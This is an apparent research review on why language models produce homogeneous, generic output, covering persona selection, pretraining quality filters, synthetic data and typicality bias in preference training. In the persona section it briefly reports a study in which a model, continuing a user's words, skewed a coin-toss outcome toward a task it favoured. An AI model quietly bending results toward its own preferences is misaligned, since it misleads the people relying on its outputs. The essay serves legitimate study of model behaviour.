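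The comparison may somewhat overstate how varied human writing is. The maths problems come from a single curriculum, whose writers presumably planned them as a set, and the researchers removed duplicates. A model writing one problem per request has no access to its earlier problems. This matters less for the feedback, which 61 teachers wrote about many different essays.

Replies to people in distress also follow a common form. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support. The researchers divided each reply into passages and labelled the passages with ten tactics, such as restating what the person said, reassuring them that their feelings are normal, giving advice, or sharing a similar experience. They then looked for a template that fitted as many of the resulting label sequences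 as possible.

The resulting template opens with optional sympathy, then restates the problem and reassures the person. It continues with advice and information, more reassurance or encouragement, and then more advice. One reply to a gamer whose fits of rage had led to self-harm begins "I'm really sorry to hear that", restates the problem, calls recognising it an important first step, and offers six tips under bold headings.

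For the first 101 posts, the template fitted 83 to 90% of the replies from each of three models, but 40% of those from hired writers with a background in psychology. Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they tested it again on replies to 1,000 posts. It fitted 60 to 83% of the replies from three newer models and 6% of popular Reddit comments. When it fitted a model's reply, it covered 81 to 92% of that reply on average.

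The 6% figure probably makes the difference look larger than it is. About 68% of the Reddit commenters described an experience of their own, and the template has no place for that, so a comment that opens with the writer's own story cannot match. The hired writers did this much less often, so they make a fairer comparison. The template is also fairly loose, since most of its parts allow two to four tactics in any order. But the same template applied to the models and the hired writers, and the gap of more than 40 percentage points between them is hard to explain by its looseness or by chance. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

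In the first study, readers gave the models' replies average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the hired writers' replies. A person who reads one such reply may find it kind and useful, and the formula only becomes obvious to someone who reads many.

### Repeated plots

Model-written stories can repeat one another in the same way. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he said the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark, though any one of these endings would seem reasonable on its own.

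To measure this in longer stories, Xu and colleagues divided each story into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from every earlier point. GPT-4 then checked whether something similar to a given segment happened in each continuation, ignoring names and small details. The score for segment i is

SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ ln pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that contain a similar event, and λ = 0.9 gives more weight to earlier points. An event that recurs in half the continuations from every point scores 0.69, and one that recurs in a single continuation out of 20 scores 3.0.

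Across 100 story prompts and plot summaries, human-written stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. The two models also shared many plot elements. When the researchers scored LLaMA-3's stories against continuations by GPT-4 instead of its own, the average rose by only 0.6 or 1.6, depending on the dataset, while human stories outscored LLaMA-3's by more than 6. Scores fell by only about 4% after LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human stories, which suggests that the score depends little on phrasing.

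The comparison with people has a weakness, though, because Xu and colleagues scored the human stories against continuations by models. The high scores therefore show that models rarely come up with what a human author wrote, but not how often 20 people would repeat one another. Both models also predate 2025.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent four current models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent novels. The counts cover names, jobs and places, not plots, so two stories about a lighthouse keeper could still differ.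 But they show that longer work can repeat specific wording too, at least when the request gives little detail.

### Web pages

People now build websites by describing what they want to an AI tool, a practice known as vibe coding. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how six such tools work and argues that the push to make them effortless encourages people to accept default designs. A blog essay, *What makes slop, slop?*, also complains about sameness and doubts that built-in instructions to avoid common choices help. Neither the paper nor the essay compares finished websites.

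*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) compared websites that 73 graduate students made for a graded assignment, each for a different real business. The course recommended a tool called Lovable, and the grading rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". The researchers converted screenshots of the home pages into embeddings and grouped them by similarity.

Six layouts accounted for 64 of the 73 sites in the grouping described in detail. The most common, a banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. Sixteen of these sites were dark and five were light, though they shared the same layout. Restaurants tended to get a large picture of food, but overall the type of business explained only about a fifth of the variation in layout.

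As with the time metaphors, the number of groups depends on the settings, ranging from 3 to 12 across the 60 tried. The effective number of designs was between 6 and 12, depending on the method. Boussioux and colleagues contrast this with an effective number of 21.6 for the kinds of business. That comparison is shaky because they calculated their preferred figure for the designs, 12, from similarity scores and the 21.6 from category counts.

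A bigger problem is that, although a few layouts dominated the class, nobody knows how alike the sites would have been without the tool. Small-business sites tend to look alike anyway, and earlier research found that websites had been converging since 2007, partly because designers used the same software libraries. The students had also attended the same lectures and seen the same examples, and some pasted the assignment's wording into their prompts.

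Recordings of nine students at work suggest how a default design might persist despite an instruction to be original. In the eight stretches where researchers could compare speech with typing, the students voiced 38 intentions and left 11 out of their prompts, including a wish to avoid AI-generated images. Of 440 spoken judgments about the results, 15 concerned originality, and most were about whether the page worked or looked nice. These counts are preliminary, because an AI model did the labelling and the researchers had not finished checking it. In a survey of 58 students, those with unusual sites rated the quality of their work hardly any higher than those with typical ones, and a student looking at a single finished page can't easily tell how many others look like it.

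## The view that the defaults come from web text

Perhaps the most natural explanation for generic answers is that the web is full of generic writing, and a model trained to continue web text produces more of it. The strongest version of the argument applies even if every page makes a particular point to a particular reader, because a model that cannot tell which kind of page it is continuing would favour sentences that fit all of them.

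### Averaging over possible contexts

On this view, a model's answer depends on where the request seems to come from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss the idea that a base model implicitly assigns probability to many hypotheses about the context of its input, such as what sort of author wrote it. In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally set off a user's message. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as if the words were inside a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and the version number of the programming language.

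If a model weighs contexts in this way, the probability of an answer is

p(answer | request) = Σ p(context | request) × p(answer | request, context),

where the sum runs over all the contexts the request could have come from. It is the answer's average probability across contexts, with likelier contexts counting for more.

Suppose the coffee company's table, with the request "write something about these numbers", is equally likely to belong to a letter to investors, a board paper on pricing, a trade magazine, a business-school exercise or a briefing for support staff. "Retention will remain an important area of focus" suits all five, so suppose it has a probability of 0.3 in each. (Any exact sentence would be far less likely, so this one stands for all sentences to that effect.) A sentence about what revenue would have been at the old revenue per subscriber has a probability of 0.6 in the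 board paper and zero elsewhere.

Averaged over the five contexts, the generic sentence has a probability of 0.3 and the specific one has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The generic sentence is more likely overall, even though the specific one is twice as likely in the only context where it is needed. If the board paper were twice as likely as any other context, the specific sentence's average would rise only to 0.2. The two sentences are equally likely overall when the board paper has a probability of 0.5.

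A generic opening also doesn't indicate the context. Because it is equally likely in all five contexts, they remain equally likely after it, and the model is just as uncertain when it writes the next sentence. A specific opening identifies the context, so later sentences can build on it.

The argument explains which answer is most common better than it explains why that answer is so common. Suppose that in each of the five contexts, a sentence specific to that context has a probability of 0.6, the generic sentence has 0.3, and a single further answer has 0.1. The specific sentences would together open 60% of replies, and the generic sentence would open 30%. Averaging over the contexts would make the output more varied, with an effective number of answers of about 6.4 overall but only 2.5 within any one context. Three replies in a row would all open with the generic sentence less than 3% of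 the time.

If the generic sentence starts with a probability of 30%, something has to sharpen the probabilities for the report to be generic nearly every time. Squaring them and rescaling them to add up to 1 would lift the generic sentence to 52%, and raising them to the fifth power would lift it to 95%. A low sampling temperature does this to individual tokens, and preference optimisation can also turn a modest lead into a near-certainty. Averaging over web text could therefore explain why the generic sentence is the most likely one without explaining why models choose it nearly every time.

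### Word frequency

The simplest version of the web-text explanation is that models repeat whatever words are most common on the web. Parikh tested it on the one-word answers in his census. For each category, he used a lexicon based on several large collections of text to look up the frequency of every answer the models gave. The models' most common answer was also the one with the highest text frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", yet it made up 4 of the 828 answers for a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in text frequency among the 122 words that models gave when asked to pick a word.

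Parikh also calculated that a program drawing from the same candidates in proportion to their frequency would give the models' favourite 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. The correlation between how common a favourite was as a word and how dominant it was as an answer was only 0.08. Frequency seems to affect which answers turn up at all, but it does not determine the favourite. Within a category, more common words tended to be given more often, with an average correlation of 0.30 and a positive one in 82 of 95 categories.

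Restricting the candidates to words that some model had given makes the test lenient, because it leaves out common words that no model offered. Parikh thinks that ignoring a word's meaning makes the test even more lenient, but it could also make it stricter. The lexicon's count for the flower "rose" includes the verb, as in "prices rose", and its count for the fruit "date" would include calendar dates.

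A more basic problem is that a text predictor shouldn't be expected to choose words by their overall frequency. "The" is far more common than "oak" but rarely follows a request to name a tree. The relevant frequency is how often people answer "oak" when asked for a tree, which a lexicon doesn't record. The students' lists are a rough substitute, and the models' answers were more concentrated than those too. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that frequency in the pretraining text cannot by itself predict convergence, but leaves open what else is involved.

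### Less variety than a web search

If assistants only passed on what the web contains, their claims about a subject should be about as varied as the claims on web pages. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the two for 27 models and 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop. They put each topic into 200 human-written templates, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". A language model broke the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. For comparison, they used the text of up to 40 top Google results for each topic.

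Wright and colleagues measured variety as the effective number of different claims. Larger samples include more rare claims, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each covered a similar proportion of the claims its source would eventually produce.

Every model was less varied than the search results, which had an average effective number of 3,110 claims. GPT-5, the most varied model, had 2,621, and most models had far fewer. Wright and colleagues estimate that a typical model has about 940 when it answers unaided and about 1,600 when it is given passages from the search results. Web text evidently contains variety that models leave out of their unaided answers but can use when given passages from it.

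Two details fit the web-text view. The most frequent claims were broad, familiar facts, which averaging across 200 differently worded requests would favour. Wright and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims on topics tied to eight countries matched Wikipedia in English or in the local language. English had a statistically significant lead for five countries, and the local language did not for any. The researchers had asked in English, which may explain some of the lead.

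The large models made less varied claims than the small ones, which is harder to explain by simple copying. Larger models are generally better at predicting text, so if only prediction mattered, they should match the web's variety more closely. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and therefore give narrower answers to requests about the same topic. Variety also rose over successive releases in three of the four model families, so the gap with search is not fixed.

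The comparison can't show at which step the variety was lost. Forty web pages may have forty authors, while each set of replies comes from one model. The top-p setting of 0.9 removed rare tokens, and all the models had been through post-training. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, separate the steps more carefully. They describe pretraining text as an already filtered version of human knowledge, partly because developers apply quality filters, and a base model as a compression of that text. They compare assistants with base models to isolate the effect of post-training, and argue that this comparison probably understates the total loss of variety.

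In an older study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) found the same mismatch in opinions. They took readers' Goodreads reviews of 742 books, which they thought the models had probably seen in training, and scored each review's sentiment from 0 to 1. The readers' average scores for individual books covered the whole range, so a model that reproduced that spread would have reviewed some books negatively. The averages for Llama-2-chat, an assistant of the time, were mostly above 0.85.

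Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems used a narrower range of algorithms than people's. This narrowing can be useful, because the models' code was more often correct and efficient. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports that newer frontier models often repeat a small set of standard answers when many answers are valid.

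### What an assistant would say

A more careful version of the web-text view holds that models learn what people write in reply to a particular kind of question, rather than copying the web's overall proportions. Because the software presents every reply as one side of a conversation with an assistant, models also learn what an assistant would say.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give a similar account, though they credit the general idea to earlier writers. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, which Marks and colleagues call personas, and a model has to learn to imitate them to predict what they write. *The Persona Selection Model* states that pretraining produces a distribution over personas, including different ideas of what the assistant is like. Post-training shifts that distribution. Each example of a request and a reply raises the weight of the personas that would have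 given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further.

Written as an idealised formula, this is

p(persona | examples) ∝ p(persona) × Π p(reply | request, persona),

where the product runs over the training examples. Suppose a courteous customer-service agent starts with 1% of the weight, and each example reply is ten times as likely from that agent as from anyone else. After three examples the odds have gone from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and the agent has 91% of the weight. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the arithmetic shows how a few consistent examples could settle the voice in which a model answers everything else.

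This partly fills a gap in the averaging argument. Post-training shifts probability from many possible authors to a few similar ones, which narrows the output. Whether the output also becomes bland depends on which authors remain. *llms roleplay characters*, a forum post about the account, argues that most developers specify only that the assistant should be cheerful, helpful and never embarrassing to the company. The model has to fill in what sort of person behaves like that, and the resulting character talks in a "customer service voice". The claim about developers is the writer's opinion, but a character with those traits might well give bland answers, such as describing a bad quarter as an opportunity.

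The persona account, unlike the word-frequency account, predicts that narrow training should change answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. On the persona account, this happens because a speaker who uses the old bird names probably lives in the past. By the same logic, training on safe, tidy replies to some requests should produce safe, tidy replies to others.

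The account also predicts that a default will suit the speaker. In the census comparison, two thirds of the American students named the United States when asked for a country. The models almost never did, even though the phrase is common on the web. This may be because a model has no home country and addresses users who could be anywhere, but that is an interpretation after the fact, and the census did not test it.

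The similarity between different developers' models is also easier to explain. Most developers want their models to have a similar character, and newer training text includes writing by and about earlier chatbots. *selection pressures on lm personas*, another forum post, notes that some other companies' assistants mistakenly say OpenAI created them. If a chatbot's false account of its origins can spread through the web, its habits of phrasing and framing presumably can too.

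There is some evidence that the assistant persona draws on characters already in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current speaker is. The assistant sits at one end, close to helpful professionals, and the same direction exists in the base models before any post-training. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant-style opening makes base models' metaphors more alike. *The Assistant Axis*, a paper on this direction, concludes that post-training steers a model towards one part of the range of personas but ties it there only loosely.

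The account predicts the assistant's manner much better than its particular answers. A helpful, knowledgeable person could just as well name a maple as an oak, and a model that reproduced the spread of such people's answers would name both. Even if the assistant is also assumed to always pick the safest example, explaining Claude Fable 5's steady preference for gouda requires a further trait. With enough traits the account can fit any default, so a fair test would fix the assistant's traits first and then predict its answers from them. Changing the speaker also did less than one might expect in Wu and colleagues' study, where asking for reviews in the voice of particular people did not solve the problem.

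Some of Marks and colleagues' own evidence suggests that post-training does more than choose among existing characters, and they do not claim that personas explain everything. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to favour and a harmful one. Although the model was continuing the user's words rather than the assistant's, it gave a probability of 88% to the coin result that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other. Its base model mostly stayed near 50% across variants of the test.

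Parikh's tests of openly published base models give the web-text view its best support. He had each model rank about six of the most common answers in every category. The base models already put the census favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. "Serendipity" is an exception, since the largest OLMo base model he tested never produced it in 199 attempts at picking a word.

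## How developers select training text, and what they treat as good

The base models in Parikh's test learned from filtered web text. Developers usually begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one of the OLMo models, the model's developers started with 252.6 billion pages and trained on about 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty.

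The developers removed most of the pages for reasons that have little to do with style. They used simple rules to filter out spam, adult sites, text in other languages, and pages that were too short, too long or full of symbols, which left 38.8 billion pages. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The developers then selected by topic and quality, and kept about a third of the remaining pages.

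### How a quality filter works

To build a quality filter, developers pick some reference text as their example of good writing and use random web pages as the contrast. A program called a classifier then learns to tell the two apart. In a simple version, it gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights of those on a page, and turns the sum s into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

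A page whose weights add up to 2 scores 0.88, and one whose weights add up to −2 scores 0.12. The developers run the classifier over the whole collection and keep the pages that score above a threshold.

The classifier learns whatever separates the reference text from other pages, which can include its subject, formality and length. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a page is true, useful or well written, so what counts as "quality" depends largely on which reference text the developers choose.

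OpenAI filtered training text for GPT-3 in 2020 by comparing it with reference text from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from schools that were larger, in cities, or in areas with more expensive homes and more college graduates.

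The researchers also looked at 10,000 opinion pieces to see which features were associated with a high score. Other things being equal, a piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport about 25 points higher. Doubling the length raised the score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or success in literary awards.

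A student's short first-person complaint about the canteen would score poorly on all these features. But the penalty for "I" and "you" is small compared with the effect of the subject, and the features together explain only about a third of the variation in scores. This evidence is too weak to show that such filters strip out personal, particular writing in general.

### Filters in current use

Most commercial developers no longer say how they choose their text, so the best evidence comes from open projects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM-Baseline and compares many text-selection methods by training a model on the text each one selects. Olmo 3 uses an adapted version of the DataComp-LM filter.

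| Collection | Example of good text | What the developers kept |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that a language model rated at least 3 out of 5 for educational value | 1.3 of 15 trillion tokens, about 9% of an already cleaned collection |
| DCLM-Baseline | OpenHermes 2.5, a set of requests with answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five | The top 10% of cleaned pages, leaving 3.8 of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6% |
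| Olmo 3 (web pages) | The same two sources, plus the chatbot conversations in UltraChat and WildChat | About a third of cleaned pages, or 1.2% of the original ones |

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a smaller program to imitate the ratings and score the remaining pages. Lowering the cut-off score from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

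DCLM's filter selects web pages that resemble answers to requests. Li and colleagues chose it by training otherwise identical models on text selected with different reference examples, then scoring the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 41.0 when the reference examples were requests with answers, 37.5 when they were a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia alone. Li and colleagues also found human judgments of a page's quality to be of limited use.

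They also tried, at a smaller scale, a method that selects for familiarity more directly, by keeping the pages that a small language model found easiest to predict. It raised the score from 27.5 to 29.0, compared with 30.2 for the classifier. In all these tests, text counts as good if it makes a model more accurate. That criterion is clear, but it doesn't measure whether a model knows many metaphors about time or only one.

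One of the sources added for Olmo 3 is WildChat, the log of chatbot conversations from which Jiang and colleagues took their open-ended requests. A web page can therefore score well partly because it reads like a conversation with a chatbot. A page written by a chatbot might score even higher, although that is a guess.

Olmo 3's developers also repeated the pages with the highest scores. One of their examples drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same approach and uses DCLM's classifier as the baseline for its own. If several developers start from the same archive and select pages in similar ways, their models will learn from overlapping text. That could make the models' answers similar even if no single filter reduced variety much.

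### From filtered text to generic answers

Filters change the mix of topics in training text. Penedo and colleagues compared samples from before and after their educational filter. The filtered sample had a much larger share of pages about education and about history, culture and politics, and a smaller share about business, finance and law, about entertainment, and about travel and property.

The change also affects which kinds of text a model predicts well. Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on the filtered and unfiltered text. The model trained on unfiltered text was better at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages, while the other was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. A different filter can have the opposite effect on code. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026),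 models trained on text from DCLM's filter predicted code worse than models trained on a sample chosen for diversity, apparently because the filter had removed too much code.

The further claim that filtering makes answers generic is an inference, but the averaging argument gives one reason to believe it. If a filter removed enough business writing to halve the board paper's share of the contexts in the coffee example, the probability of the specific sentence about revenue would fall from 12% to 6%, while that of the generic sentence would stay at 30%.

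A model trained on the raw web might well write blander reports than one trained on selected text, because much of what developers throw away is the most generic text on the web, such as advertising, template pages and the same notice copied across thousands of sites. Exact copies alone made up 67% of Olmo 3's pages after the first round of cleaning. Some pipelines also target predictable text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) imitates common selection procedures, and one of its steps flags text that is highly predictable or highly irregular, since both are undesirable for training.

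An experiment could show whether filtering makes answers more or less varied by changing only the filter and counting the different answers each model gives. In the best-known comparisons, Li and colleagues instead measured accuracy, and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured loss, which is the average penalty a model receives for its predictions. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going over the text many times.

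Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did best with the unfiltered sample. The test text was fairly clean, including educational pages and synthetic textbooks, so these models must have learned something about good pages from the ones that filtering discards. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the larger models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole archive, using no filter might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training.

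Researchers with less computing power or text reach different conclusions. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German-language models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. The filter selected text for coherence, factual density and clear teaching. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that small high-quality collections lack diversity.

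These results are only indirect evidence about variety. The lower loss is a slight reason to expect more varied output from a large model trained on unfiltered text. But predicting web pages is different from replying to requests, and a model could predict pages well and still name an oak every time it is asked for a tree.

Penedo and colleagues released the models from their comparisons, which would allow a better test. They include models trained on 350 billion tokens each of filtered and unfiltered text. Someone could have both rank the census answers, as Parikh did with other base models. If the model trained on educational pages gave the favourites a much higher probability than the other model did, the filter would be the likely cause. The test would cover only one filter and fairly small models, and even the "unfiltered" text had been cleaned.

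### Pages that models write or rewrite

Developers increasingly change the wording of pages as well as selecting them. After the main stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage, called midtraining, on about 100 billion tokens. About 57% of those tokens came from sources that *Olmo 3* labels synthetic.

Some of this material began as human writing. Qwen3, a model from another developer, rewrote web pages about mathematics, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. Another source consisted of Python programs that had been rewritten in two rounds, one of them to improve their style. The mixture also included worked reasoning from several other models, and requests with answers from an earlier fine-tuning dataset.

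Rewriting a page can preserve its facts while replacing the author's phrasing, examples and order. If one model rewrites a million pages by a million authors, the facts may remain as varied as before, but the style will be largely that of the one model. A model trained on the rewritten pages will learn that style along with the facts.

The census answers give a sense of the possible size of the effect. Suppose a share w of the passages in which someone names a tree came from models that say "oak" 95% of the time, and the rest from people like the students, who did so 31% of the time. A new model that matched this text exactly would say "oak" with probability

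0.31 × (1 − w) + 0.95 × w.

If a fifth of the passages come from models, the rate is 44%, and if half do, it is 63%. It cannot exceed 95%, the rate in the models' own text. Learning from other models can therefore spread a default from one developer to the next and sustain it, but something else must have produced it originally.

Synthetic text made up only about 1% of Olmo 3's training data before post-training. It might matter more than its share suggests, because much of it consists of questions followed by answers. An assistant's conversations have the same form, so the assistant may draw on this text more than on ordinary pages. *Olmo 3* notes that even small amounts of such task data tend to have an outsized effect on test results. The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning, where the share of synthetic text can be larger because other models' answers can make up much of the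 dataset.

Olmo 3's developers judged each source by whether it improved benchmark scores. From an outside collection of web text rewritten by language models, they kept only one of five kinds, question-and-answer pairs. The other four did worse than ordinary web pages. The developers did not report whether the rewriting models' style carried over to Olmo 3. Some of it probably did, but how much reaches an assistant's answers is unknown.

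### Repeated training on generated text

Generated text also enters training data by accident, because people publish it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, cite an estimate that models now write up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora. New models train on these pages, and people publish what those models write, which later models train on.

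Early experiments trained each new model only on the output of the one before. After enough rounds, the output became useless, a result known as model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a metaphor appears in one of every 1,000 replies on average, a random sample of 1,000 replies will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the metaphor can't learn it, so it is unlikely to return in later rounds.

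Later researchers kept the original text and added generated text to it, and this largely prevented collapse. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, and each batch brings a random error with variance σ². If every generation learns only from its predecessor's output, the errors accumulate, and after n generations the variance is nσ². Now suppose each generation adds a new batch to all the earlier ones. The nth batch is then only 1/n of the data, so it adds just σ²/n². The total,

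σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

never exceeds σ² × π²/6, or about 1.64σ². Vu and colleagues cite work claiming that the same limit holds for all models.

The limit applies to random error, but assistants also err in a consistent direction. If they say "oak" far more often than people do, training on their text makes a new model favour "oak" too, however large the sample, as in the calculation above. Keeping the human text limits this effect but does not remove it, so a model can avoid collapse and still lose some variety.

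Vu and colleagues tested what happens when several models train on one another's output. They trained one copy of OPT-350m, a small open model, on school maths and two other copies on different sets of science questions. In each of 15 rounds, they pooled text generated by all three models and trained each model on a mixture of the pool and older data. When generated text made up half the mixture, the models got better at one another's subjects. In one case, a model's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model originally trained on that task. When the share of generated text approached 100%, performance tended to get worse.

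They describe the models' performance as becoming more homogeneous. Models can perform similarly without giving the same answers. For example, two models can become equally good at maths but explain it in different words. They suggest that the similarity Wenger and Kenett found in creative tasks might come from this kind of exchange, but say that establishing this would need much more research.

Their set-up is closer to practice than those of the early experiments. They conclude from published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers reuse old data and add newly collected web text with each release. The evidence for recent models is limited because companies stopped giving details about their training data after about 2023.

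The experiment differs greatly from real training in other respects. It used very small models, fine-tuned on 12,500 examples per round, and all the new text was model-generated, whereas a real crawl also brings in new human writing. It also used no quality filters. Such filters could reduce the share of generated pages, or increase it if they favor text that resembles a chatbot's.

Llama-2-chat, which wrote the uniformly positive book reviews in Wu and colleagues' study, came out in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT, when the web held much less generated text than it does now. Models evidently did not need several generations of training on generated text to develop their defaults, though such training may have strengthened some of them since.

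## The view that judges reward the familiar

By 2023 developers were training assistants such as Llama-2-chat on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. If those people favor whatever sounds familiar, their judgments could narrow a model's answers even if its training data contained no AI-generated web pages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this happens throughout the industry. They attribute it to typicality bias, the tendency of judges to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. In their example, a model is asked for a joke about coffee five times, and each time it tells the one about the coffee that files a police report because it got mugged.

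The idea comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They also accept information less critically when it fits what they already expect. None of these findings came from people comparing chatbot answers. However, a 1989 study by Meyers-Levy and Tybout, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that people rated new products most highly when the products departed moderately from expectations. The psychology makes a typicality bias plausible, but preference data are needed to establish whether it exists and how large it is.

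### From a slight bias to a dominant answer

For a single request, preference optimisation looks for the model π with the highest value of

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers y. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model knows three equally good coffee jokes and tells them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Switching entirely to the first joke would cost β × ln(1/0.5), or 0.69β, while switching entirely to the third would cost 1.61β. The penalty therefore makes it cheaper to concentrate on an answer that was already common.

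*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the standard derivation of the best π. Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, ln π(y) equals ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, so π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Zhang and colleagues then split the reward into two parts:

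r(y) = q(y) + α ln π₀(y).

Here q is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the typicality bias. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives the text, because a model trained to predict huge amounts of writing gives conventional writing a high probability. Since exp(α ln π₀(y) / β) is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the best model becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y) / β).

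Without a bias, the exponent is 1 and the three jokes keep their original probabilities. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which makes the most common joke more likely.

| α/β | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 1.6 |

The bias, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a tiebreaker between equally good answers, can also override quality. The third joke becomes more common than the first only if its quality is higher by more than (α + β) × ln(0.5/0.2). With β at 0.1 and no bias (α = 0), that threshold is 0.09, a gap at which unbiased judges would prefer the third joke in 52% of comparisons. Raising α to 0.57 raises the threshold to 0.61, or 65% of comparisons. If unbiased judges preferred the third joke in 60% of comparisons, it would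 still be rarer than the first.

The derivation simplifies real training by using the same π₀ for the starting model and for the measure of familiarity. Preference optimisation usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. If the two differ, the best model's probability for a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times the base model's probability to the power α/β. The bias still favours what is conventional in ordinary text, but fine-tuning may already have changed which joke is most probable.

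This account better explains why different models give the same answer. Base models from different developers learn from overlapping text and probably rank the jokes in a similar order. A bias towards the top of that order would push all of them to the same joke, even if the developers hired different judges.

### Estimates of the bias in preference data

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

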